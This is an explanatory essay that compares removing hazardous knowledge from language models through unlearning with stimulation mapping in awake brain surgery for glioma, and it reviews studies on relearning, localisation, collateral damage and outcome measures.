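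The two goals also need different tests. One common test tries to detect whether a particular document was in the training data. A model could pass it for every document in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the subject from other sources. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider this test inappropriate for dangerous knowledge. In the study of invented authors, the goals coincided because the forget set contained all the training examples about the two authors, but nobody can list every training example about hazardous biology.

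Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data comes closest to producing the model that unlearning tries to match, one that never saw them, although filters miss some. A filtered model is therefore a useful baseline for how much training it takes to regain the removed knowledge. If an unlearned model regains it much faster than a filtered model learns it with the same data and settings, the unlearned model probably kept some of it. By this standard, the unlearning method RMU fell far short of deleting the knowledge in Shilov and colleagues' experiment.

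If an unlearned model takes as long to relearn a dangerous capability as a model trained on filtered data takes to learn it, removing more of the same material is unlikely to help much. Any remaining hazard comes from what the model can work out from harmless knowledge, or learn quickly because of it. The developer could widen the margin to remove some of that knowledge too, which would cause more collateral loss, or rely on other safeguards.

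This standard works only when someone can say which training examples produced the ability. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities that arise from many different kinds of example, such as detecting edges in images. Skill at planning experiments probably arises the same way, so a developer could not remove it by retraining the model without a clear set of documents, and would have no filtered model to use as a reference for successful removal.

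## How surgeons find the tissue they must not cut

Changing the width of a margin trades one harm for another, unless the surgeon also learns something new about the tissue. Glioma surgeons can learn more during the operation by passing a weak electric current through a small patch of brain while the patient talks or moves, and watching for errors. This technique, called stimulation mapping, appears to let surgeons remove more tumour while causing fewer lasting deficits.

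### Why anatomy is not enough

Textbooks place speech production in Broca's area, in the lower part of the left frontal lobe, but its position varies from person to person. *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection* (Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger, 2008) combined maps from 250 patients into one chart of the brain's surface. Stimulating even the most sensitive square centimetre of the frontal lobe disrupted language only about 30% of the time. Some speech sites lay well outside Broca's area.

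A surgeon who relied on the textbook could therefore leave tumour in tissue that this patient doesn't use for language, or cut tissue that the patient needs but that lies somewhere unexpected.

A tumour makes both mistakes more likely. As it grows, it pushes the surrounding brain out of place, and functions can move to other tissue. Ius, Angelini and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Evidence for potentials and limitations of brain plasticity using an atlas* that scans before surgery therefore can't reliably predict whether a surgeon can safely remove a given area. Cutting only inside the visible tumour isn't reliably safe either, because working brain tissue can survive within it.

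### An awake operation, step by step

In *The SAFE-trial* (2020), Gerritsen, Klimek and colleagues describe the procedure at their Dutch and Belgian hospitals. Local anaesthetic numbs the scalp, and the brain feels no pain. The anaesthetist sedates the patient while the surgeon opens the skull, then stops the sedation once the membrane over the brain is open.

The surgeon touches the brain with a probe whose two tips are 5 mm apart and passes current between them for a few seconds. This briefly disables the patch underneath. For language mapping, the patient must be awake to name pictures or repeat words while a neuropsychologist listens for errors. If the patient suddenly can't speak, the patch is probably necessary for speech. In areas that control movement, the current instead makes a muscle twitch, so surgeons can map those areas even in patients who are asleep.

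The surgeon starts with a low current and raises it until it has an effect or reaches a preset limit. Sanai and colleagues began at 1.5 milliamps and went no higher than 6. Too much current can trigger a seizure, which the surgeon stops by dripping ice-cold fluid on the brain. The team also recorded the brain's electrical activity, because a seizure too small to see could cause the patient to make an error, and tissue that was safe to remove would then look important.

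Patients sometimes make mistakes for no particular reason, so one error is weak evidence. Sanai and colleagues had patients count, name pictures and read words, and tested each patch three times on each task. They classed a patch as a language site if the patient failed a task in about two of the three attempts, and marked it with a numbered label.

The surgeon then removes the tumour around the marked sites while the patient keeps talking. If the patient's speech or movement falters, the surgeon stops cutting immediately.

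Surgeons also need to map below the surface, where bundles of nerve fibres connect distant areas. Cutting a bundle can disable a function even if every site on the surface is intact. When the surgeon gets close to one, the team stimulates the deeper tissue with a stronger current, 8 to 16 milliamps in the Dutch and Belgian procedure. If the patient falters or a muscle moves, the surgeon stops cutting in that direction.

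*Beyond the cortex, early deficits, late recovery* (Nassor, Mousazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 44 patients which suggests that losing part of the uncinate fasciculus, a tract linking the frontal and temporal lobes, can make it harder to name people. Three months after surgery, 47% of patients who had lost part of the tract had trouble naming famous faces, compared with 10% of those whose surgeons had preserved it. The tumours were in different places, so the tract may not explain the whole difference. Mapping protects only the functions that the team tests, and a patient can lose the ability to name people but still count and read normally.

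### What a negative map can show

Surgeons used to make a large opening in the skull and keep testing the brain until they found at least one language site. They trusted a negative result elsewhere only after finding one, because it proved that the probe was working. With these large openings, they found language sites in 95 to 100% of operations.

Sanai and colleagues tried a smaller opening, which exposed the tumour and up to 3 cm of brain around it. If they found no language site there, they didn't search beyond that area. They found at least one language site in 145 of their 250 patients (58%). Of the 3,281 patches they tested, 94.3% showed no effect on language.

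One week after surgery, 22.4% of patients had a new or worse language deficit. The share fell to 9.6% after a month and 2.4% after three months. At six months, four of the 243 surviving patients (1.6%) still had a deficit. Surgeons removed all the visible tumour in 59.6% of patients.

A negative result means only that stimulating certain patches with a certain current caused no consistent errors during certain tasks. The current may have been too weak, the tasks may not have tested the function that the tissue supports, or neighbouring tissue may have taken over that function during the few seconds of stimulation. Sanai and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some language sites and that removing these could have caused deficits.

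Deficits after surgery suggest how often mapping might have missed a language site. In 129 patients, surgeons mapped the temporal lobe and found no language site. Twelve of these patients had a deficit after surgery, and in two it was permanent. Among 59 patients with no site found in the frontal lobe, 12 had temporary deficits and one had a permanent deficit. The rates of permanent deficit, 1.6% and 1.7%, are almost the same as the rate in the whole group. A negative map therefore seems about as safe a guide as a positive one, though two cases in 129 are compatible with a true rate above 5%.

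How often surgeons find a site depends on the patients and the method as well as the brain. *Awake Craniotomy in Patients With Language Deficits* reports that surgeons found functional boundaries in 43 of 48 patients, all of whom had language problems before the operation.

The 1.6% figure doesn't show how much mapping helped, because Sanai and colleagues had no comparison group. They compare their results favourably with earlier studies, but much of the apparent advantage comes from following patients for longer, as they partly recognise. In the earlier studies, 7 to 20% of patients had got worse by 30 days, and their own rate of language deficits after a month, 9.6%, falls within that range.

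### How close to a language site surgeons should cut

Sanai and colleagues always left 1 cm of tissue around each language site to protect its function. Widening this margin leaves more tumour behind, the opposite of what happens when surgeons widen the margin around a tumour. The 1 cm rule draws on earlier operations for temporal-lobe tumours, in which permanent language deficits were less common when surgeons stayed more than 1 cm from the nearest language site.

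Surgeons have good reasons to keep some distance from the tissue they must not cut. The map has only about one test site per square centimetre, so this tissue may extend beyond the label that marks it. Cutting can also harm tissue that the surgeon never touches. Sanai and colleagues had suitable scans for 38 patients with language deficits after surgery. Five of them showed damage from poor blood supply beside the surgical cavity, though none of the five had a permanent deficit.

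*Surgical management of World Health Organization Grade II gliomas in eloquent areas* (2010) argues for cutting right up to the functional tissue. Grade II gliomas grow slowly, and patients often live with them for many years. The review reports permanent deficits in fewer than 2% of patients, whether or not surgeons kept a fixed distance from that tissue. Surgeons who left no margin removed more tumour, but more of their patients got temporarily worse and needed rehabilitation.

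The surgeon stimulates the brain's surface and the fibre tracts throughout the removal, and sets the boundary from these fresh results instead of a map made at the start. Using a fixed distance partly compensates for an imprecise map, much as a wide data filter can compensate for a poor classifier.

The review didn't compare patients randomly assigned to surgery with or without the 1 cm rule, so differences between surgeons could have affected the result. It also concerns slow-growing tumours. A temporary deficit, such as two months of poor speech, matters more to someone with glioblastoma, who may live for little more than a year. A deficit can also leave them too unwell for radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The case for dropping the fixed distance is therefore weaker in glioblastoma, even if permanent deficits are equally rare.

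### More tumour removed and fewer deficits

*Contribution of intraoperative electrical stimulations in surgery of low grade gliomas* (Duffau, Lopes and colleagues, 2005) compared patients at one hospital department before and after it adopted mapping. Surgeons operated on 100 patients without mapping between 1985 and 1996, and on 122 with mapping between 1996 and 2003. Severe permanent deficits fell from 17% to 6.5%, while complete removals rose from 6% to 25.4%. The surgeons also took on harder cases, with the share of tumours in eloquent areas rising from 35% to 62%.

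*Impact of Intraoperative Stimulation Brain Mapping on Glioma Surgery Outcome* (De Witt Hamer et al., 2012), a much larger comparison, is a meta-analysis of 90 reports covering 8,091 patients with gliomas of various grades. Severe deficits lasted beyond the early recovery period in 3.4% of patients with mapping (confidence interval 2.3 to 4.8%) and 8.2% without it (5.7 to 11.4%). Surgeons removed all the visible tumour in 75% of patients with mapping and 58% without. Nearly all the tumours in both groups were in or near eloquent tissue.

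Two later meta-analyses cover high-grade gliomas, the fast-growing kinds that include glioblastoma. *Impact of intraoperative stimulation mapping on high-grade glioma surgery outcome* (Gerritsen, Arends and colleagues, 2018) found many more complete removals with mapping. *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas* (Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies of 2,689 patients to compare awake surgery that used mapping with surgery under general anaesthesia.

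| Comparison | Harm without mapping | Harm with mapping | Removal without mapping | Removal with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffau and colleagues, low-grade | 17% severe permanent deficits | 6.5% | 6% complete | 25.4% complete |
| De Witt Hamer and colleagues, various grades | 8.2% late severe deficits | 3.4% | 58% complete | 75% complete |
| Gerritsen and colleagues (2018), high-grade | 21% complications of any kind | 13% | 47.7% complete | 79.1% complete |
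| Nowacka and colleagues, high-grade | 21% deficits at three months (general anaesthesia) | 13% (awake) | 83.0% of tumour on average (general anaesthesia) | 87.4% (awake) |

In each comparison, patients who had mapping also had more tumour removed and fewer deficits. A change in caution alone could not produce both improvements, because bolder surgeons would remove more tumour but also cause more deficits. Mapping may reduce the number of patients who lose function for any given amount of tumour removed.

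Sanai and colleagues found that only about one in 18 of the patches they tested was a language site. This suggests that a surgeon without a map would have to avoid a whole region to protect a few square centimetres, and might still cut through a language site elsewhere.

The 13% and 21% in the 2026 meta-analysis are uncertain because they come from only two studies with very different results. Deficits affected 3.3% of awake patients and 8.6% of the others in the first study, compared with 22% and 33% in the second. The combined rates fall about midway between the two studies' rates and don't describe the patients in either study well. The first study also included low-grade gliomas. The size of the 38% relative reduction is uncertain too, with a confidence interval from 9% to 58%.

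Nowacka and colleagues also report a hazard ratio for death of 0.70 in favour of awake surgery, but this figure is unreliable. For three of the four studies behind it, they estimated the hazard ratio by dividing one median survival time by the other and squaring the result. If deaths occur at a constant rate, as they assume, the result should not be squared. In one study, median survival was 15.4 months with awake surgery and 13.2 months under general anaesthesia, which gives 0.86, not the 0.74 they report. The four ratios as printed also average about 0.83, not 0.70. The figures for deficits and tumour removal don't depend on this calculation.

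### Whether mapping causes the better results

Nearly all this evidence is observational, so something other than mapping could explain the better results. Awake patients must stay calm and follow instructions for hours, which favours younger or less ill people. Hospitals that offer awake surgery also tend to have experienced teams and better equipment, such as ultrasound or dyes that make tumour cells glow. Nowacka and colleagues could not adjust for patients' fitness before surgery because many of the studies didn't report it consistently.

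Duffau and colleagues compared one department with itself, which removes some of the differences between hospitals. But surgery and imaging improved in many ways between 1985 and 2003, and surgeons gained experience. The study can't separate those changes from the effect of mapping.

Selection can also make mapping look worse than it is, because surgeons tend to use it for the tumours closest to language areas. *Eloquent Lower Grade Gliomas, a Highly Vulnerable Cohort*, a study based on the LoG-Glio registry, found that awake surgery was associated with more permanent deficits. It attributes this to harder cases and warns against concluding that surgery under general anaesthesia is safer. That explanation may well be right, but selection might also explain some of the results that favour mapping.

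Results are also mixed on whether surgeons remove more tumour when patients are awake. *Intraoperative electrocorticography–guided glioma surgery* compared awake and sleeping patients whose surgeons all used recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Awake patients had more tumour removed on average, but the difference was no longer significant in an analysis of 58 patients that adjusted for other factors. *Awake Glioma Surgery with Intraoperative Mapping* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of low-grade gliomas in which surgeons removed about as much tumour from awake patients as from sleeping ones, but awake patients had better long-term neurological outcomes. Awake surgery would still be a better trade-off if it removed the same amount of tumour with less damage.

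Random assignment would balance these differences, but the only randomised trial in the 2026 meta-analysis had just 53 patients, too few to show whether awake surgery helps or harms. In that trial, published in 2007 and carried out in India, median survival was six months after awake surgery and seven months under general anaesthesia. Nowacka and colleagues suggest that this result was partly because the trial included tumours in all locations, though its title refers to eloquent cortex. They also point out that survival was unusually short in both groups.

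The best observational evidence in glioblastoma comes from a study that matched 134 patients who were awake during surgery with 402 similar patients who were asleep. At three months, 22% of the awake group and 33% of the asleep group had deficits. By six months, both rates had risen, to 26% and 41%, so some of the later deficits probably came from tumours growing back. Matching also corrects only for differences that the researchers measured.

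Awake patients in that study lived significantly longer only if they were under 70, had few or no neurological symptoms, or were in good general health, according to The ASCO Post's *Neurologic and Survival Outcomes After Awake Craniotomy for Glioblastoma*. The researchers said two further studies, SAFE and PROGRAM, would test their findings.

### The SAFE trial

SAFE is a randomised trial designed for 246 adults with glioblastoma in or near eloquent areas. Half have an awake operation with mapping, and the other half have surgery under general anaesthesia with no monitoring of brain function. Surgeons may use scans and ultrasound in either group. Patients can take part only if their surgeon considers both operations suitable and they are well enough to manage most normal activities.

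The trial's two main outcomes are the share of patients who score worse on a stroke scale six weeks after surgery and the share with no more than 0.175 mL of enhancing tumour left on a scan within 48 hours. Measuring both in the same randomly assigned patients directly tests whether mapping improves the trade-off.

SAFE can't separate the effect of mapping from that of being awake, because the patients in its comparison group are asleep and have no mapping. *The PROGRAM-study* compares patients mapped awake, patients mapped asleep and patients with no mapping. But its researchers don't assign the operations at random, so it will have the same problem with patient selection as earlier studies.

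SAFE began in April 2019, and its investigators have not yet published any results. CenterWatch's *The SAFE-Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry last updated in November 2023, lists it as still recruiting. Another copy, BiotechHunter's *The SAFE-Trial*, gives expected dates of September 2026 for the last main outcome measurements and September 2027 for the end of the study. *Awake Craniotomy for Eloquent Region Glioblastoma Classified by Tumor Location* (Li, Weng and colleagues, September 2026) still described the value of awake mapping in glioblastoma as debated.

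The trial may not settle that debate. Gerritsen and colleagues chose its size by assuming that mapping would reduce deficits from 15% to 3%, an 80% reduction. If the true reduction is the 38% in the 2026 meta-analysis, the rate would fall only to about 9%, and SAFE would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Counting deficits at six weeks also includes many that later disappear.

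SAFE has a better chance of detecting a difference in tumour removal than in deficits, as Gerritsen and colleagues assumed that complete removals would rise from 25% to 50%. The trial could therefore show that mapping raises the rate of complete removal without showing a clear change in deficits. That result would still support mapping if the confidence interval for deficits ruled out a substantial increase.

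## Whether useful abilities can be located inside a network before cutting

A surgeon who stimulates a patch of brain learns whether the patient can still speak without it. A developer removing a dangerous capability could similarly map which parts of the network support the harmless abilities nearby. The map has to come from interventions on the network, because a component that is active while the model uses an ability might not be necessary for it. Selective Gradient Masking avoids the search by giving the dangerous capability a location during training, but this doesn't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

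### Disabling a component and restoring it

The weakest evidence for where a network stores an ability is correlational. Researchers run many sentences through a model, record its activations (the numbers its neurons produce), and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from them. If a probe can predict which sport an athlete plays from one layer's activations, that layer contains the information, but the model may not be using it.

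Ablation is closer to stimulation mapping. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average value, and measures which abilities get worse. A related technique changes the output gradually. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes Knowledge Neurons, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to recalling a fact, then suppresses or amplifies those that contribute most to see whether the model's answer changes.

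Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a form of it called causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model put the probability of "Seattle" at 0.923. Random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then ran the noisy prompt again, but replaced the activation $h$ at one position and layer with the one from the clean run. The tracing effect is the probability this restores:

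$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt, restored } h) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy prompt}).$$

A large effect means that the restored activation carries enough information to bring back the answer. It doesn't prove that the model needs that activation, since another might do just as well. To test whether the model needs it, a researcher can put the same activation from the noisy run into the clean run and check whether the answer disappears. The location is also approximate, because Hase and colleagues usually restored five neighbouring layers at once.

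### Why a clean map may not exist

Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they encode concepts as overlapping patterns across the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts, each as a direction in a plane. Only two of the directions can be at right angles to each other. The third overlaps with at least one of them, so a change along it also affects another concept. Real layers have thousands of neurons but represent far more concepts than neurons.

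Subjects with overlapping representations aren't always close in meaning. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, made models unlearn certain people, places and other entities, then tested them on different entities with strongly overlapping representations. Factual accuracy on these other entities fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.052 when they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen entities. The two sets of removals may not have been equally thorough, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a retain set built only from subjects close in meaning to the target could miss this damage.

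In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether unlearning does more collateral damage in models whose representations are more tangled. They trained six small models on Wikipedia, using Selective Gradient Masking for anywhere from none to all of the training. The more they used it, the more the models' representations of biology separated from those of other subjects. They then ran three ordinary unlearning methods on every model, rather than deleting the reserved weights.

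For the same amount of biology forgotten, the most tangled model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the most separated ones under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed more than the overlap, but the result makes it likely that tangled representations are one cause of collateral loss.

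A behaviour can also be spread through the whole network, so that cutting at one site would miss most of it. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained probes to detect toxic language at each layer of a Llama model and found that the direction representing toxicity changed greatly from layer to layer. An objective like RMU's reduced toxic output by only 2 to 3%, while a method that used a separate direction for each of nine layers reduced it by 6 to 24% across four models.

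### Where a fact appears and where editing works

Hase and colleagues used their tracing results to test an assumption behind much of the earlier work, that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and tried to replace each with a false one using ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a single layer. They repeated this at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer.

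Tracing was almost useless for predicting how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there.

Tracing predicted editing success poorly partly because editing worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. In a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

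Edits at many places in a model can override a fact. This is convenient for correcting errors but risky for removing hazards, because the model can give the new answer while the old knowledge remains elsewhere in its weights. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which deals with models that handle both images and text, therefore distinguishes components that help produce an answer from those where an edit can change what the model has stored.

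### Looking up a fact and writing it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the weak results from tracing. A model recalls a fact in stages. When it reads an athlete's name, some layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the representation of the name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into the next word. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find these later components, because they affect the answer most directly. Editing them blocks one way of retrieving the fact but leaves it stored in the model.

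The researchers looked for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used probes to find the layers where an athlete's sport first became readable, then trained only those layers to change the sport the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. These edits tested whether the layers were involved in recalling the sport, since the probes could show only a correlation.

The edited models had learned the new answers to prompts of the form "plays the sport of". When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the other edited models. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the removed knowledge came back in models edited at the locations identified by causal tracing, compared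 with about 20% in those edited at the lookup stage.

This relearning test was informative for only one of the editing tasks, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. But Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the weights directly. They identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely alter them. Ablating these vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover through attacks.

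### Planting knowledge in a known place

A poor result from localised unlearning could mean that location doesn't matter, or only that the researchers found the wrong location. Two teams tried to find out which was true by inserting facts into weights they had chosen beforehand, but they reached opposite conclusions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing methods for finding the weights that hold a fact. Each method ranked the candidate weights, and unlearning in the top tenth worked no better than unlearning in a random tenth, and usually worse. For a controlled test, they taught a model about a set of invented authors using all its weights, and about some further authors by changing only a random tenth of the candidate weights. They then tried to make the model forget the second group, working either in that tenth or in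 a different one.

Knowing the true location gave no detectable advantage across four unlearning methods, including RMU, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The balance between forgetting and retention was nearly identical in each pair. Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and confined each group's details to a different 5% of the weights they used. They then tested whether unlearning methods, meant to remove three groups' details and keep the rest, changed the right weights. On their score, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

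The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though it suppressed people's email addresses very well. A simple method restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915. It suppressed the addresses about as well as SimNPO and did less harm to the model's general ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details, models edited with the simple method also leaked the fewest removed addresses. But for phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

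The two studies' results may differ because of where the knowledge worth keeping was stored. Lee and colleagues had trained all of their model's weights on the retained authors, so the target region held some of that knowledge too, and cutting there was no safer than cutting elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues stored knowledge about the people to keep and the people to forget in separate weights, so a method confined to one set could not change the other. Similarly, a surgeon could remove a tumour more safely if it contained no working tissue.

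The teams also measured success differently. Lee and colleagues compared how much the model forgot with how much it retained, while in both *LACUNA* and *Mechanistic Unlearning* the clearest gains from precise targeting appeared when researchers tried to restore the removed knowledge. Targeting the correct location may therefore make removal more durable without improving the initial results. Some of the advantage in *LACUNA* may also come from the training objective, which differed from SimNPO's, whereas Lee and colleagues changed only the location.

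Neither experiment shows where a normally trained model stores what it learned from ordinary text. Boglioni and colleagues accept that this knowledge may not be in any one place, and suggest confining sensitive material to chosen weights during training. The successes also involve simple facts, such as an athlete's sport or an email address. A skill such as planning an experiment probably uses much more of the network.

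Even a good map of a network's abilities can go out of date, because each round of training changes the weights. For this reason, *Navigating by Old Maps* warns about relying on a static map. Surgeons avoid this problem by mapping the brain again as they cut.

### Marking what must not change

Ronchetti's Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, published in October 2026, identifies the directions a layer uses for harmless questions close to the target and blocks any change to the weights along them. It doesn't require anyone to locate the hazard.

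The method starts with 2,076 harmless questions, each matched to a harmful one with similar vocabulary. The model reads the harmless questions while the software records the activation $h$ entering a chosen layer at every token. The software then averages the products of these activations into a matrix,

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^{\top},$$

and finds the matrix's main directions, those in which the activations are largest. It keeps as many as it needs to account for 95% of the activations' total squared size, and these become the columns of a matrix $V$. The projection

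$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes from any input whatever lies along those directions. When the developer trains the model to get worse at hazardous text, each change to the weights $\Delta W$ acts through this filter, as $\Delta W P$.

In two dimensions, suppose that harmless questions always produce activations along the first axis. Then $V = (1, 0)^{\top}$ and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

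A harmless question might produce the activation $(3, 0)$. The filter turns this into $(0, 0)$, so the layer's output stays the same whatever $\Delta W$ is. A harmful question might produce $(3, 2)$, which the filter turns into $(0, 2)$. Training can then change the model's response, but only through the second number. If a harmful question produced $(2, 0)$, the method could not change the response.

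The protection is exact only for activations that lie within the marked directions. On average, up to 5% of the squared size of the recorded activations lies outside them, and a new harmless question may use directions that the original 2,076 did not. Adding questions enlarges the marked region, which leaves fewer dimensions available for cutting. In one measurement, the region took up 16% of a layer's dimensions with 100 questions and 27% with 500.

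Ronchetti recorded activity without disabling anything, so this isn't a functional map in the surgical sense. The method protects every direction that was strongly active during the harmless questions, whether or not the model needed it to answer them. Similarly, a surgeon who spared all the tissue that was active while the patient talked would protect speech but might also leave tumour that could safely be removed.

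### What the hard stop cost

Ronchetti tested the method on four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, using text about cyberattacks as the hazard and editing only the last quarter of the layers. The figures below are for the 95% setting.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Hazardous cybersecurity test | General knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
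| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the matched harmless questions. Ronchetti calls this figure accuracy, but it counts any answer, right or wrong. Granite's score on the general exam fell by 20 points while it still answered nearly 100% of the harmless questions, so the measure can miss serious damage. Ronchetti also reports no loss on this measure for a version of Qwen trained without the projection, so it can't show what the projection protected.

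Qwen refused far more harmful requests but kept most of its hazardous knowledge, scoring almost as well as before on the multiple-choice test. Ronchetti concludes that the method steers a model towards refusals it already tends to give. This would explain why it had no effect on SmolLM, which hardly ever refused to begin with.

A surgeon who spares all the tissue that the map shows is working leaves behind any tumour inside it. Some surgeons also leave 1 cm around a language site, and the setting in Ronchetti's experiment works like that margin. Raising it from 95% to 99% protected more directions in Granite. The model's score on the general exam recovered from 32.3% to 43.3%, but its score on the hazardous test also rose, from 28.1% to 33.3%.

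The evidence is against the hard stop as an explanation for Gemma's small improvement. If protecting directions had kept the training from removing the hazard, protecting fewer of them should have let it remove more. But at the 90% setting, which protects fewer directions, Gemma still answered about 25% of harmful requests, slightly more than at 95%. Gemma's existing tendency to refuse, or the choice of layers, may matter more.

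Ronchetti trained Qwen both with and without the projection, keeping the rest of the training the same. When the prompt began with one harmless question and its answer, the model trained with the projection answered 15.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained without it answered none. Ronchetti argues that training without the projection had damaged the model's ability to process the harmless example. If so, the projection preserved an ability that attackers can use to get harmful answers.

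Ronchetti also reports that the protected model resisted relearning, but it had very little to relearn. The method had lowered its score on the hazardous test by about 24 questions out of 1,987, so recovering half the loss would have meant about 12 more correct answers.

### When a small step must do harm

Sometimes no choice of directions can spare the retained ability. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) proved a condition for this for a single small step of unlearning.

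Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set. A step $\Delta w$ in the weights changes the two losses by about $g_f \cdot \Delta w$ and $g_r \cdot \Delta w$. Suppose the developer wants the loss on the forget set to rise by at least $Q$, limits the step to length $R$, and wants no rise in the loss on the retain set. Provided that some step of that length could achieve $Q$ at all, the theorem establishes that no step meets all these demands if and only if

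$$g_r \cdot g_f > \lVert g_r \rVert \sqrt{\lVert g_f \rVert^2 - Q^2 / R^2}.$$

The condition depends on the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, any step that damages the hazardous knowledge also damages the useful knowledge. If they are at right angles or further apart, the developer can take the most effective step against the hazard without harming the useful knowledge. In between, the best harmless step runs at right angles to $g_r$, and for an angle $\varphi$ it achieves a share $\sin\varphi$ of the forgetting that an unrestricted step could. At 30 degrees that share is one half, and a developer who wants more forgetting from a single step must accept some harm to the useful knowledge.

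Chen and colleagues use the product $g_r \cdot g_f$ as a measure of how hard unlearning is. In an image classifier, it rose almost in proportion to how similar they made the forget set to the retain set. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it was about 50% higher on average when the retain set included paraphrases of the material to be forgotten.

The theorem treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only for small steps. A very different set of weights might still remove a dangerous capability and keep its harmless neighbours, so the theorem doesn't prove that the two are inseparable. A developer can also require less forgetting at each step and take more steps, although in the researchers' image experiments the task became harder as unlearning went on. The condition concerns average loss over the retain set, so a step can satisfy it while harming a small subject such as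 virology, if the model improves enough on the rest of the set.

Chen and colleagues also built an unlearning algorithm that checks the condition before every step and stops when it predicts unavoidable harm. In one test the algorithm stopped slightly late, after performance on the retained data had begun to fall, and the researchers suggest stopping a little before the calculated limit.

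## What counts as damage: lost function in patients and lost ability in models

An unlearning algorithm can stop before it does harm only if the developer's measure of harm is sensitive enough to detect it. Brain surgeons face a similar problem, because a patient can lose the ability to find words or do a demanding job while doctors' most commonly used score hardly changes.

### The Karnofsky scale

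Karnofsky and Burchenal introduced the Karnofsky performance scale in 1949 to summarise how well people with cancer could function. It runs in steps of ten from 100 (no sign of disease) to 0 (death). A doctor scores patients on how well they can work, manage their own care and do without help. People who score 80 or more can carry on normal activities. Those between 50 and 70 can't work but can live at home, and those between 10 and 40 need institutional or hospital care.

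The Karnofsky scale has no separate items for language, memory, vision or behaviour, as Fernandez Eng, Guzman Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Narrative Review on Karnofsky Performance Status in Patients With Brain Tumors*. Losses in these areas lower the score only if the doctor notices their effect on work or self-care. The review cites a study of 273 people with brain tumours in which up to 36% of those with good scores had significant cognitive problems. In another study it cites, of 71 people with malignant brain tumours, only 46% of those scoring 90 or 100 passed a standard test of capacity to consent to treatment.

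Doctors also differ in how they interpret changes in the score. *Changes in functional connectivity are associated with functional independence* follows earlier work in treating a change of 20 points as clinically meaningful, but it also reports changes of 10 because a fall from 80 to 70 can already matter a lot. Under the original definitions, a patient whose score falls from 80 to 70 is no longer able to work.

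Fernandez Eng and colleagues would keep the scale because decades of research rely on it, and add more detailed measures. One is a neurological examination that takes about four minutes and covers nine functions, including gait, strength, vision and language. Another is a 32-item questionnaire on everyday tasks such as housework, paperwork and using devices.

### What a closer look found in Denmark

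Brennum, Engelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Glioma surgery with intraoperative mapping*, looked for much smaller losses, counting every deficit that any health professional had recorded, including mild and cognitive ones. They reviewed 92 consecutive patients who had awake operations with mapping between 2010 and 2014 for suspected slow-growing gliomas in eloquent areas.

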